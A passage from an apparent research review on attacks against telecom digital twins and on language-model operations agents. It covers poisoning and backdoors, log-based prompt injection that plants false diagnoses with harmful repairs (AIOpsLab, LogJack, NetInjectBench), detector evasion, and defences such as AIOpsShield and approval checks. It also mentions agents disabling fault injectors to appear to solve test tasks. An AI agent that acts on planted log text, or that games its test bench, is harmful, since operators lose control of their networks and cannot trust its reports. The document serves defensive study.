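| Decision tree | 99.94% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Random forest | 99.97% | 99.97% | 80% |
| Neural network | 97.92% | 97.53% | 99.99% |

The poisoning barely changed the detectors' accuracy on other traffic, so an engineer who checked only the overall score would miss it. It also took effect early in training. After 4,000 training steps of 32 flows each, the neural network was 95% confident that a flow from a denial-of-service attack was benign. In another test with three planted flows from different attacks, its lowest confidence that any one of them was benign was just under 90%.

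The last column of the table, which Li and colleagues call an attack success rate, is the model's confidence about the single flow they planted. They did not test whether the detector would also pass similar flows. A distributed denial-of-service attack consists of thousands of flows that differ in length and timing, so a detector that misses only one of them will still detect the attack. The poisoning would be more useful for an intrusion that needs only a single connection, provided the attacker can reproduce the planted flow closely.

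The attack also depends on many copies of one example, which an operator could find by searching the training data for duplicates. Li and colleagues suggest removing outliers but did not test this. The twin plays little part in the experiment. The flows come from an ordinary dataset, and the result would presumably be the same for any detector trained on them.

### What newer work adds

As of late 2026, the 2024 simulation still appears to be the most direct test of poisoning on a network twin. Research on forecasting models outside telecoms has moved on to attacks that are harder to detect, which are arguably a better guide to what a capable attacker would do.

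A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker poisons a forecasting model's training data so that the model remains accurate on clean inputs but predicts a shape the attacker chose when the trigger appears in recent history. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker runs an outside platform that trains the model for the victim. The victim can inspect the model's architecture but finds nothing wrong. Later, the attacker activates the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or spoofing their readings in transit.

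*Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of electricity distribution, describes an attacker who designs a backdoored forecast to disrupt the decisions that grid operators base on it, rather than to make the forecast as inaccurate as possible. A small error when the grid has little spare capacity can do more damage than a large one when it has plenty.

The same could well be true of mobile networks. A backdoored traffic forecast would pass the test on the previous day's traffic, because the trigger would be absent. The operator would see no ruined forecasts until the attacker activated the trigger. However, unlike the fake twins in the Milan simulation, the attacker would need to influence the live inputs as well as the training.

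Attacks can also target the synchronisation between a twin and its network. Liang and Zhang use the term "twin drift" for a twin that diverges from the real network because someone has replayed, delayed or poisoned its updates. *Digital Twin Networks for 6G Wireless Systems* (2026), a survey, lists impersonation, fake identities, interception and replay as ways to cause it. According to the survey, a design by Gehrmann and Gunnarsson provably mitigates these attacks by protecting the integrity of each synchronisation message. Research on network twins has yet to resolve the problems of intermittent connections and the overhead of keeping huge numbers of small devices synchronised. Both can leave a twin out of date without an attack, which should make a deliberate delay harder to recognise.

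A monitor may still be able to detect some attacks when a twin is degraded. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, tested a detector on three datasets from industrial control systems, with twins that were out of sync or had data from only part of the plant. The detector, which looks for inconsistencies over time and needs no labelled examples of attacks, remained reliable and raised a limited number of false alarms. Industrial plants run more steadily than mobile networks, so the result may not carry over. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models*, also studied industrial twins, but from the attacker's side. They used reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to generate misleading inputs for a model that was already trained.

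Neural networks that predict a network's performance, such as RouteNet, have received much less attention from attackers. *On Effectiveness of Graph Neural Network Architectures for Network Digital Twins (NDTs)* (2025) compared several designs on real internet measurements and found them accurate. It also warned that large errors in predicted service quality could lead to bad decisions and destabilise the network. That is a good reason to test the effects of deliberate errors, but such published experiments are hard to find.

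Cleaning up after an attack is another neglected problem. Removing a fake station stops its updates but doesn't undo what the global twin has already learned from them. *Network Digital Untwinning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to remove selected data from a twin, for reasons that include privacy and regulation. An operator that discovered a poisoned contribution would face a similar task, or would have to retrain the twin from an older copy.

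### From a wrong forecast to a switched-off cell

A forecast does harm only when a person or program acts on it, and cell switching is the fastest way for that to happen. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a control loop that collects load, queue and power readings from base stations, updates the twin, forecasts demand and compares plans for putting cells to sleep. The loop carries out a plan only if coverage, capacity and delay stay within set limits.

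Suppose a small cell will carry 80 Mbps at eight o'clock, but a poisoned twin forecasts 10. The large cell covering the same area carries 90 Mbps and can handle 150 in total. The system expects a combined load of 100, which is within that limit, so it puts the small cell to sleep. The real load is 170, which overloads the large cell and slows its users' connections, much as in the nine-cell emulation where false load data misled a power-saving app. The capacity check doesn't prevent this because it relies on the same false forecast. Even without an attack, putting base stations to sleep can lengthen users' delays, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spatio-temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2021) points out.

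With accurate load readings, the system could wake the small cell within minutes. The disruption would last longer if the system prioritized its forecast over the readings, or if the same error recurred every evening.

A forecast that is too high only wastes electricity. Mean absolute error does not distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, so even a reliable figure for the Milan simulation would not show whether an attack would harm customers or raise the electricity bill. *A Tutorial on Learning-Based Radio Map Construction* (2026) proposes a more useful measure for a related problem, in which false signal reports hide a gap in coverage. It recommends reporting how often an attack changes a specified coverage decision, as well as how much it increases the error. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues connected their models to a real or emulated network,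 so they could measure forecast errors and misclassified traffic but not outages.

Zhang and colleagues point out in the conference paper that operators also use traffic forecasts to decide where to expand the network and which equipment to upgrade. This planning takes months. If a forecast underestimates growth in one district, its residents could have slow connections until new equipment arrives, long after someone has corrected the model. Planners have time to compare forecasts with measured traffic, though, so they would probably catch errors as large as those in the Milan simulation before approving a budget, but they might miss a steady bias of 10%.

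## Experiments on language-model agents that run operations

Attacks on forecasting models and radio apps mostly work by changing numbers. An operations agent also reads text, such as error logs and fault tickets, and outsiders write some of it. Researchers have begun to test whether attackers can use this text to make an agent choose a harmful repair. Most of their tests use web applications and cloud services, and a few use simulated network tasks or emulated networks.

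### How outsiders' words get into the logs

When a request fails, a well-designed system records what went wrong and what the user sent. If someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, the log will usually contain that username, because an engineer may need it to find the problem. A user can therefore put a sentence in the log by typing it in place of a username.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions, notes that cloud providers are right to record text faithfully even when an attacker may have chosen it. Every program that later reads the log then receives that text. A language model has to work out which parts of a log entry come from the provider's system and which are only quoted, and it can get this wrong.

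### A false diagnosis with a repair attached

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests this weakness most directly. AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations. The attacker in the paper is an outsider who has no password, knows nothing about the agent, and can only use the target's public website or programming interface.

The attacker causes errors, and the system logs them along with the attacker's text. That text gives a technical-sounding explanation for the errors and recommends a repair. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. When the agent collects the logs, it finds an explanation that fits the errors it is investigating, and it adopts both the diagnosis and the repair.

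In this attack, the agent keeps its goal of fixing the fault, and the planted repair looks like the quickest way to do it. Ordinary prompt injection instead gives the model an order, typically to ignore its instructions and do something else. With the two fibre routes, an ordinary injection would order the agent to shut the southern route, whereas this attack would plant a diagnosis that attributes the errors to that route's equipment and presents isolating it as the usual remedy.

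Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to find shortcuts that satisfy a goal on paper without achieving what people wanted. Pasquini and colleagues call their method "adversarial reward-hacking" because the attacker supplies the shortcut.

### 180 trials on three web applications

The team ran its tests on AIOpsLab, a public test bench for operations agents, using three applications made of many small cooperating programs: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. It tested two agent designs, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account.

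The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious source of software packages, replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes, or weakening a security setting. There were 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair. The team ran each one five times, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the application before each trial.

A trial counted as a success for the attacker if another model, o4-mini, judged that the agent's final solution matched the harmful repair. The researchers checked 20 of o4-mini's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The average success rate was 90%.

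| What varied | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version | 93% |
| | Malicious package source | 88% |
| | Weaker setting | 88% |

The application mattered more than the agent's design. In the hotel service, the attacker could only get text into records of the web addresses that users had requested. Web addresses can't contain spaces and many other characters, so the system encoded them and garbled the message, which the agent then often ignored. (An 82% success rate implies 11 failures for the hotel service, but the team's breakdown of failures counts 13. The difference is too small to matter.)

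Only 5.5% of the attacker's requests to the online shop left text in the telemetry, compared with about 75% for the social network, yet the attack on the shop still succeeded 92% of the time. Logging less is therefore a weak defence unless the operator cuts nearly all logging.

In a smaller test, the agent ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert. With Flash and GPT-4.1, which the team considered the hardest combination to attack, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded.

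These rates measure how often the agent chose the harmful repair, not how much damage the repair did. The applications had no real fault, so the agent only had to explain the errors the attacker caused. During a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the true cause, which might make it less likely to accept the false cause the attacker planted.

### Orders that failed and detectors that missed

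For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues attached ten ordinary prompt injections from public sources to the same kind of harmful repair. They tested these on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest combination for the attacker, and switched off the model's optional external safeguards. None of the injections succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of the runs, ignored it in 43%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

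The results differed sharply even though the attacker delivered the text in the same way and wanted the same sort of repair. But the ten injections were well-known types that developers train models to resist, so the result doesn't mean every order would fail.

The team also tested three detectors that scan text for prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted diagnosis, while DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. The detectors probably missed so many because they scan for attempts to take control of a model, and a planted diagnosis reads much like an engineer's note.

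Shah (2026) found in *LogJack* that the log format helps to hide an attack. Of 32 attack texts planted in realistic cloud logs, Microsoft's detector caught one, which openly claimed to override the system, and Google's caught none. Both detectors recognised the same texts outside the logs, so an operator that tests such a filter on bare examples could badly overestimate its protection.

### Why true details make the false repair more convincing

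Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added facts of their own to the planted diagnosis. In one trial, the attacker's text did not contain the exact name or version of the web server software, but the agent looked up both and included them in its report.

An engineer who has to approve that report may conclude that the agent investigated the fault properly, because the version number is correct and an outsider would not normally know it. The agent did examine the server, but the version number doesn't show that this version caused the errors. To find that out, the engineer would have to check, for example, whether the errors began after a software change or who sent the failed requests.

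This finding is concerning because several operators rely on human approval for risky changes. However, the study did not show the reports to engineers, so it did not measure how many they would have approved.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in synthetic records of real types of cyberattack and gave the records to GPT-4o mini, a small model, acting as a security analyst. Direct orders to classify an attack as harmless never worked, but false claims that a security administrator had already cleared the entry worked 68% of the time.

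The most successful method imitated the end of the log and added a false verdict. When the model wrote summaries and had no defences, this method corrupted 96% of them. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None contained an explicit "benign" label, so software searching for that label would have missed them all. Restricting the model to prepared sentences reduced the rate to 38%.

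### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes the parts of telemetry that users write. Before deploying the agent, the operator sends a harmless marker through every public entry point it can find and searches the telemetry to find where it appears. A language model then writes a template for each type of record that contained the marker. The template separates the fields an outsider can fill from those the system writes.

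When the agent later requests a log, the software replaces each user-written value with a neutral label such as "username 12", always using the same label for the same value. The agent can therefore see that one user caused 500 failures, but can't read what that user typed. Human engineers can still open the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the team used the same tool to find entry points for both the attack and the defence, so any that the tool missed would have been neither attacked nor defended. A real attacker might find one of these, although the operator has the advantage of access to its own source code.

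Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether removing the text made the agent less useful. They gave a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve troubleshooting tasks, three times each, with no attack. The agent completed 18 of the 36 runs with the full telemetry and 17 with the cleaned telemetry. They conclude that the loss of usefulness is negligible.

The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The names of the twelve tasks show only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database account, and neither depends on what a user typed. In the three tasks that required analysing the fault, the agent failed every run with or without the defence, so these tasks couldn't reveal any loss in performance caused by the defence. *SREGym* (2026), a newer test bench, also criticises AIOpsLab because agents can find and disable the program that creates the faults. An agent could then appear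 to solve a problem without diagnosing it.

The defence is most likely to hide faults caused by a particular input. If a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an unusual character, the defence hides the character that would explain the crash. The agent would see repeated crashes linked to "username 12" but couldn't tell what was special about that name. It could pass such cases to an engineer, who can read the original text.

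Security work depends even more on text from outsiders, because that text is often the evidence of an intrusion. *SecureCAI* (2026) reports that filtering suspicious input reduced a security assistant's performance by 15% on average, because the filter also removed legitimate evidence. That filter worked differently from AIOpsShield, but the result suggests that removing text may hurt performance more in some jobs than in others.

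Fault tickets are also a problem for a telecom operator, because a tool that removed the customer's words would leave little to read. The customer writes almost all of a ticket, whereas a log entry is mostly system text with a few fields from the user.

### Results on newer models

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The 12-point gap between them suggests that better models resist the attack more often, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Shah tested a wider range in April 2026. He gave eight models a set of cloud records and tools for running commands, and intercepted the commands before they could take effect. He ran five trials per model with each of 32 planted texts, and used ten harmless records as a control.

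The table shows the results when the instructions said that the model could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command with harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
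| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 nearly always did. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records, so an operator would have good reason to keep it off live systems even without the threat of attack.

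The middle column is harder to interpret because Shah counted a command as dangerous if it matched a list of patterns, such as changing access rights or reading credentials, and a legitimate repair can match too. Claude Opus 4.6 ran slightly fewer such commands with planted text than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran them in 0 of 50 trials without planted text and 31 of 160 with it, even though it flagged the text as suspicious in most trials. It avoided the attacker's command but sometimes ran a different risky one.

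GPT-4o acted on about half of the planted commands in *LogJack* and 96% of the planted diagnoses in the AIOpsLab trials. These rates are not directly comparable because the experiments differ too much. Shah counted an attack as successful only if the model copied the command exactly, and included some crude texts. Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent repair and tailored each text to the application and the surrounding errors. A model that scores well on *LogJack* might therefore do worse against an attacker who has studied the target.

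An attack that rarely succeeds can still work if an outsider repeats it, and failed requests take very little effort. No attack succeeded in 160 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out repairs, the share of trials in which they ran the planted command fell below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran it in 30%. An operator can enforce this restriction more reliably by withholding the tools for making repairs. The agent's report may still contain the false diagnosis, though, and would then reach the person who decides on the repair.

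### Agents that configure and troubleshoot networks

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested network tasks directly. The agent received a job, such as investigating packet loss, together with a ticket, log, chat message or extract from a manual. It then chose one of six simulated tools. Five read data or opened a ticket, and the sixth changed the network's configuration. The main failure was an unapproved configuration change.

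Half of the 80 attack scenarios used obvious orders, and the rest used plausible claims, such as that a manager had approved the change or that a supplier considered it urgent. The team ran every scenario on three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 240 attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action.

| Defence | Obvious orders | Plausible claims |
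|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, obvious injected instructions worked two-thirds of the time. They never worked on GPT-4o in the AIOpsLab trials, so resistance to ordinary prompt injection evidently depends on the model. Even these three models differed widely. With the second check in place, Qwen2.5 still took an unsafe action in 29% of attacks, while Llama 3.1 took none.

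The approval check is a separate program that compares the proposed change with the operator's change-management records. The device, the tool, the exact change and the time must all match an approved request. The check stopped all 240 attacks and allowed all 30 legitimate changes, whereas the outright ban blocked the legitimate changes too.

The models themselves were no harder to fool. The program had to block 82.5% of their proposals, the same as the share of attacks that succeeded without a defence. The program's perfect score was also nearly guaranteed, because no attack scenario came with a valid approval and the attacker couldn't alter the records. Shayoni and colleagues state this assumption. The result still shows that an operator doesn't need a model that resists every trick if another program controls what the model can do.

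The check suits planned work better than emergencies. An urgent repair usually has no approved request, so someone has to create one, probably after reading the agent's diagnosis. If the planted diagnosis convinces that person, the attacker's repair will have a valid request.

A fixed list of permitted commands has a similar limit, because a permitted repair can still do harm on the wrong machine. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) proposes such a list for security agents. Its threat model includes planted text that makes an agent act against a healthy machine and cause an outage.

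More realistic tests let an agent investigate an emulated network over several steps. Jiang (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, found that larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong, but still struggled to locate the fault and identify its cause. An agent that detects a problem but struggles to explain it might well accept an explanation supplied by an attacker.

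*FaulT-Bench* (2026) tested three agents with the same diagnostic tools and inaccurate tickets. Its 200 scenarios covered eight network layouts. In 72 scenarios, a user reported a fault on a healthy network. SADE diagnosed a fault in 24% of these cases, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did so in 11%. When a real fault existed but the ticket blamed the wrong device or cause, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

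These tickets imitate honest mistakes and didn't include a harmful repair, but they suggest one reason for the 90% success rate against the web applications, which were also healthy. When a network has a real fault, an agent looking for it can find evidence against a false explanation, but a healthy network has no real fault to provide a competing explanation. No experiment has yet tested this by planting the same text with and without a real fault.

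In *FaulT-Bench*, the wording of a ticket also changed accuracy by up to 14.5 points. The difference depended on how much of the ticket an agent could verify against the network, not on how confident the ticket sounded. An attacker would therefore have reason to include some true, checkable facts.

### Agents as 6G orchestrators

In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026), who also worked on the attacks on radio apps described earlier, propose putting a language model in the RAN intelligent controller to direct today's specialised apps as tools. They argue that these apps now work against each other. One may switch off cells to save electricity while another tries to get the most out of every cell. They also argue that none of the apps can read a supplier's fault notes or turn a business goal into settings.

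One proposed design addresses two likely objections to language models, that they are too slow and too prone to invent things. It would use large models only for decisions that take longer than a second and small, compressed models for faster ones, leaving millisecond scheduling to the existing apps. To deal with invented answers, it would treat the model's output as a proposal, check it against formal rules and try it on a digital twin.

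Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) make a similar case in *6G Needs Agents* for agents whose actions must pass through fixed policies. Gajjar and Shah warn that an attacker could hide an instruction in a phone's crash report or a system log and cause anything from a local loss of service to a widespread collapse of routing. They write that unless researchers can prove limits on what the agents can do, such networks "will remain too vulnerable for real-world deployment". *Intellicise Wireless Networks Meet Agentic AI* (2026) also warns about agents that keep learning from tampered data while the network appears to run normally.

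These warnings are based on reasoning about designs. Gajjar and Shah measured how much text an agent has to process when it validates an Open RAN system, and their attack is an illustration. Ferrag and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and memory use, and found no single model that met all their requirements. Neither result shows how often an attack on a radio network would succeed.

The measurements on other systems support part of the warning, showing that outsiders can get text into logs and that many models act on it. But the instruction in Gajjar and Shah's example is a direct order to ignore the network's priorities, a type that GPT-4o resisted and small models often obeyed. This is a problem for their own proposal, which recommends small models for speed and openly available models on the operator's premises for privacy. The models in *NetInjectBench* were both small and open, and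 they took unsafe actions in most of the undefended attacks.

A twin with accurate data would show that a repair overloads a link, but it probably would not show the danger of replacing a program with an older, insecure version, because traffic and delay would look the same until someone exploited the vulnerability.

There is the least evidence about the agents that could do the most damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, found fairly strong evidence on agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that change configurations or run without people. Radio networks fit this pattern. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation* (2026) describes a language-model rApp on an Open RAN 5G testbed that needs an operator's approval before it changes a configuration.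 It is hard to find a published experiment that plants a false diagnosis in the logs of such an rApp and measures what happens to the phones.

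## Observation of a production network: wrong inputs as a cause of outages

Incorrect data has repeatedly, though accidentally, caused outages in at least one large long-distance network in service, which experiments alone could not show. Krentsel and colleagues, of Google, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Technion in Israel, reviewed the reports on every major outage in a cloud company's wide-area network from 2019 to 2024. Incorrect inputs to the central controller were the most common root cause, accounting for more than a third of the outages. The researchers do not name the company in the paper, but they identify the network as Google's in the slides for their 2026 conference talk.

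The causes they describe are all faults, mostly software bugs, and none is an attack. They give the share of outages but not the number, so "over a third" could mean a handful of incidents or dozens.

The share of outages caused by wrong inputs may also be specific to this network and period. Krentsel and colleagues note that an older study of more than 100 Google outages did not find wrong inputs to be the leading cause. They suspect that the fixes from that study have since become common practice, which would leave other causes as the leading ones. They also note that the older study included networks without a central controller. Engineers at other cloud companies told them informally that wrong inputs cause outages there too. Similarly, a notice that Userlane (2023) relayed from its cloud provider describes automation that misjudged links in one region as faulty and shut them down. These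 accounts rule out a problem unique to Google but do not establish how common it is elsewhere.

### Topology, demand and drains

Google's controller needs data on what the network can carry and what customers want to send. The first input is the topology, a map of the links and their capacities. The map includes capacities because a link is often a bundle of several connections, and cutting some of them leaves the link working at a lower speed. Software assembles the map from the link states that routers report, the company's own model of the network and its maintenance records.

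The second input is traffic demand, a table with a row for each router where traffic enters the network and a column for each router where it leaves. An entry of 100 in row A, column D means that 100 units of traffic per second enter at A bound for D. The servers that send the traffic, rather than the routers, measure these figures, so the table can be wrong even when every router works correctly.

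Operators can also "drain" a router or link by marking it so the controller sends no traffic there. Engineers do this before maintenance, and automatic systems do it when equipment seems faulty. A drain records an intention, so it is harder to check than a measurement.

Dozens of services with millions of lines of code collect and combine the data before it reaches the controller. A bug in any of them can turn accurate readings into a false input.

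### How a software update hid a third of the network

In one outage, engineers updated some of the regional programs that collect link data from routers and use it to map the region. The update contained a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order of events. When the bug was triggered, the programs made their maps before receiving data from all the routers and left out working links.

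Another program joined the regional maps into a global map that lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller worked out the best paths for this smaller network and could not fit all the demand onto it. Traffic was throttled at the source and the remaining paths became congested, while the links missing from the map presumably had spare capacity.

Krentsel and colleagues cite a Google Cloud report from February 2023 for this incident. IsDown's *Multiple services are being impacted globally within Google Cloud* (2023) reproduces what appears to be the public notice of the same outage. According to the notice, the outage lasted about an hour and affected networking, computing and database services, among others.

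Wrong demand figures can do similar damage. In another major outage, a new version of the measuring software added up the servers' traffic incorrectly and reported only part of it. The controller planned routes for only the reported traffic, and the unreported traffic caused severe congestion. The attacker in the four-counter example creates the same error on purpose.

Safety mechanisms made some of the faults worse. A bug in one router maker's operating system duplicated certain telemetry messages, and one copy in each pair, at random, reported that an interface had received no packets. The readings jumped between zero and the true value, so automatic protection against unstable links drained healthy links. Another time, an over-sensitive automatic drain removed many healthy routers from use. Conversely, the topology software partly ignored a genuine drain and counted the capacity of a router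 that the controller should have avoided.

### Why testing the controller does not help

In the outage with the missing third, the controller had no bug and found the best paths for the map it received. Engineers have good tools for proving that a configuration or controller behaves correctly, and others for rehearsing changes on an emulated network, but these tools don't check whether the inputs are correct. A proof that the controller never overloads a link holds only for the links and traffic in the controller's inputs.

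Google did have some checks on the inputs themselves, including one that the map wasn't empty and another that no region was empty. The faulty map passed both because every region still had some capacity. In a different outage, a bug removed many routers from many metropolitan areas, but the input still met the rule that every area must have at least one router.

A stricter rule that rejects any map missing a third of the network would have stopped this outage, but it would also reject an accurate map after an earthquake, when the controller most needs current data on which links have failed. Comparing inputs with past values has the same weakness. According to the slides, wrong inputs are often "possible values but not current ground truth", and these can be detected only by comparing them with the network's present state.

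### Hodor, the 2024 proposal

Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2024) first proposed such a comparison in *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs*. Their system, Hodor, was only a design. It would collect raw signals from the routers, correct any that contradicted each other, and then test the controller's inputs against the corrected signals.

The correction works because traffic entering a router must also leave it, unless the router drops it. In one example, the counters at the two ends of a link into router B disagree. B receives another 23 units from elsewhere and sends out 75 and 24, so the doubtful link must be carrying 75 + 24 − 23 = 76.

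In a test on data from the Abilene backbone, Hodor's demand check caught 99.2% of the faulty tables when two of the 144 demand figures were set to zero, and all of them when three or more were. The paper left open how well Hodor would cope if several routers reported the same wrong value.

Drains were the hardest input to check. If a drained router can still forward packets, the drain may be a mistake, or engineers may be about to replace a part. The 2024 paper suggests attaching a reason that software could verify to every drain, and requiring the routers at both ends of a link to announce a drain of that link. Both measures would also make it harder for an intruder to take healthy equipment out of use with a false drain.

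### How CrossCheck repairs the evidence

CrossCheck, the working system that followed, reads data directly from the routers and keeps it in a separate database, so that a bug in the controller's supporting software doesn't also corrupt the check. It collects four status signals for each link, two from each end, showing whether that end detects a physical signal and whether it is exchanging regular test messages with the other end. It also collects the byte counters at both ends and the routers' forwarding tables, which show where each router sends traffic.

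CrossCheck can use the forwarding tables to trace every entry in the demand table along its path and add up the load that each link should carry. If the demand table is right, these predicted loads should match the counters.

Measurements that should agree never match perfectly. Over two weeks, Krentsel and colleagues found that the two ends of a link agreed on its status 99.98% of the time, and that traffic into and out of a router matched to within 0.21% for 95% of routers. Predicted loads were much less accurate. They were within 5.6% of the measured load on three quarters of links, but the gap was 15.3% at the 95th percentile, mainly because routes sometimes changed during the measurement.

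A wrong counter can also cause a gap. CrossCheck therefore estimates each link's load in five ways before checking the demand table.

| Estimate of the load on a link | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | Counter at the near end | 1 |
| Bytes received | Counter at the far end | 1 |
| Predicted load | Demand table and forwarding tables | 1 |
| Balance at the near router | Loads on that router's other links | Up to 1 |
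| Balance at the far router | Loads on that router's other links | Up to 1 |

The two balances use the same arithmetic as Hodor. Since the readings for a router's other links may also be wrong, CrossCheck repeats the sum 20 times, each time picking at random from the available readings for each link. It takes the most common result as the router's estimate and weights it by the share of the 20 rounds that produced it.

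CrossCheck then groups estimates that lie within 5% of each other, adds up the weights in each group and picks the group with the largest total. It does this for every link but keeps only the result with the highest confidence. It then repeats the process with that value fixed, settling one more link each time until every link has a load. Good readings in one part of the network can therefore correct bad ones nearby.

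CrossCheck uses the demand table as evidence even though it is also testing that table. Demand figures come from servers, so a bug in the routers' counters won't affect them, and they can break a tie. The whole repair step proved essential in a simulation of GÉANT, a European research network, with 30% of the counters corrupted. CrossCheck wrongly rejected more than 90% of correct demand tables without repair, but fewer than 2% with full repair.

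### The verdict on the inputs

CrossCheck checks the demand table by comparing the repaired load on each link with the predicted load. On Google's network, a link passes if the two are within 5.588% of each other, and the table passes if more than 71.4% of links do. Both limits came from a two-week calibration when the inputs were known to be good. The 71.4% limit was set just below the lowest share of passing links seen in those weeks.

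Counting the mismatched links across the whole network helps to distinguish a broken router from a demand table with many errors. A broken router causes mismatches only on the links around it, whereas such a table causes them almost everywhere.

The topology check is simpler. CrossCheck takes a majority vote among the four status signals and a fifth signal, which is whether the repaired load is above zero. Krentsel and colleagues report that the vote caught every wrong topology in their log of outages.

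### Four weeks on live data

Google did not let a research prototype interfere with its network, so the team ran CrossCheck as a shadow deployment. It read live data for four weeks, but its verdicts did not affect operations. Each run took about 10 seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every few minutes.

The move from the laboratory to production exposed two sources of mismatch that were not caused by bugs. Some routers count packet headers, which the demand figures exclude, so predicted loads were consistently 2% too low. The counters also include traffic that leaves a data centre and returns directly without crossing the wide-area network, but the demand table does not. The team had to correct for both.

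During the four weeks, a new software release caused a database to count all demand twice. The figures stayed doubled for most of three days before someone noticed and reversed the release. The existing checks missed the error, but CrossCheck's score dropped steeply when it began. The database was a copy, so the error did not affect the live controller, though some less important capacity-planning systems used the false figures.

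CrossCheck raised no false alarms in four weeks of normal operation. That is impressive given such noisy data, but the period is short. A checker that averaged three false alarms every four weeks would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

The single detection is much weaker evidence. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection rate, and the error was very large because it doubled every figure. It was also the only wrong input known to have occurred. If CrossCheck and the engineers had both missed a subtler error, nobody would have counted it as a miss.

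The team also ran CrossCheck on stored data from a real outage in which a wrong topology input caused all the healthy links at one router to be drained. CrossCheck detected that the links were working. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that a full deployment could have prevented the outage. That seems plausible, but prevention also depends on what happens after the alarm, which a shadow deployment can't test.

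### Simulated errors in the inputs and the telemetry

Because real errors were rare, the team created thousands of artificial ones, using 2,000 snapshots from Google's network and public data from Abilene and GÉANT.

| Simulated fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing demand equal to 2–3% of the total | 74% detected |
| Missing demand equal to 5% or more | 100% detected |
| Up to 30% of counters set to zero at random | No false alarms |
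| Up to 25% of counters zeroed or scaled, at random or router by router | No false alarms |
| Up to 4% of routers reporting no forwarding entries | No false alarms |

The first two rows cover errors that only remove demand. Raising some demand figures and lowering others was a harder test because the total stays about the same. Results were only slightly worse on Google's network but worsened more on the small Abilene network, because increases and decreases often cancelled out on the same link.

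CrossCheck can tolerate 30% corrupted telemetry according to the paper's abstract, but about 25% according to the slides. The lower figure is safer to quote because it covers more kinds of corruption.

These results probably overstate CrossCheck's performance a little. The team calculated the simulated counter readings from the demand tables, then added noise to match the real network's. The live network also had packet headers and returning traffic that somebody had forgotten to include, and a network simulated this way has no such omissions.

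### What changes when the errors are deliberate

Krentsel and colleagues do not discuss attackers or malicious inputs. They attribute wrong data to bugs, and their simulations draw the errors at random, so any lesson for security is an inference.

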